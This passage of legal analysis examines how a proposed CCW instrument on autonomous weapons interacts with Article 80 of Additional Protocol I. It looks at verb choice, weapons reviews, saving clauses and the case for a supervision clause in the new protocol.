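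A new treaty would not implicitly repeal Article 80. Under the general law of treaties, a later treaty displaces an earlier one only where the two are incompatible, and only between states that are parties to both. A state can obey both a detailed rule on training operators and the general duty in Article 80.

The choice of verbs is a greater danger, because if a text only recommends what Article 80 requires, a government can cite it as evidence that states regard the requirement as good practice rather than law. The chair faced this problem with a clause saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He removed the clause, and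 Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

Weapons reviews raised the same difficulty. The December draft listed them among things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", although Article 36 already requires them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) objected to the phrase, citing the existing duty. Turkey's statement on 4 September, in a UN transcript, describes the paragraph on reviews as using "must", so the group seems to have corrected the verb.

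In its statement, Turkey accepted the "must" clauses only as reflections of duties that each state already has, and refused to acknowledge them as customary law. This reading helps a claimant against a party to Protocol I, because it treats that party's existing duties as unchanged. But it gives a claimant against Turkey no new evidence that customary law requires supervision.

States could also treat a detailed list as the most they have to do. A government that had tested its weapon, trained its operators and set up a mechanism for handling incidents might claim that it had taken "all necessary measures", even though nobody routinely checked what the weapon hit. A court should reject that defence, because what is necessary depends on the weapon and its use. The list would still be useful evidence of what governments thought a careful state should do, even if the instrument was not binding.

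Treaties usually address these risks with a saving clause, which preserves existing obligations. Article 2 of the CCW already provides that nothing in the convention or its protocols detracts from the parties' other obligations under humanitarian law, so it would cover a new protocol automatically. However, Article 2 does not confirm that any particular duty exists, so a government could accept it and still deny that Article 80 had ever required it to look for unlawful strikes.

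A better clause would state that parties to Protocol I already have to give orders for autonomous weapons and supervise their use, and that the measures in the new text are a minimum. It could leave customary law as it stands for other states, which would make the clause easier for Turkey and the United States to accept. If supporters proposed the clause and then dropped it to reach consensus, a government could cite the deletion as evidence that states disagreed about the duty. If they thought the clause was likely to fail, relying on Article 2 would be safer than proposing it.

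The new instrument would also need its own supervision clause. Article 80 covers the execution of "the Conventions and this Protocol", not of later treaties. If a CCW protocol banned autonomous weapons that target people, Article 80 alone would not oblige a party to check that its forces obeyed the ban. A clause in the new protocol could do so, and could extend the duty to civil wars and to states that have never joined Protocol I. Meanwhile, parties to Protocol I must still take the necessary measures "without delay" and cannot wait for the expert group to finish in 2028.
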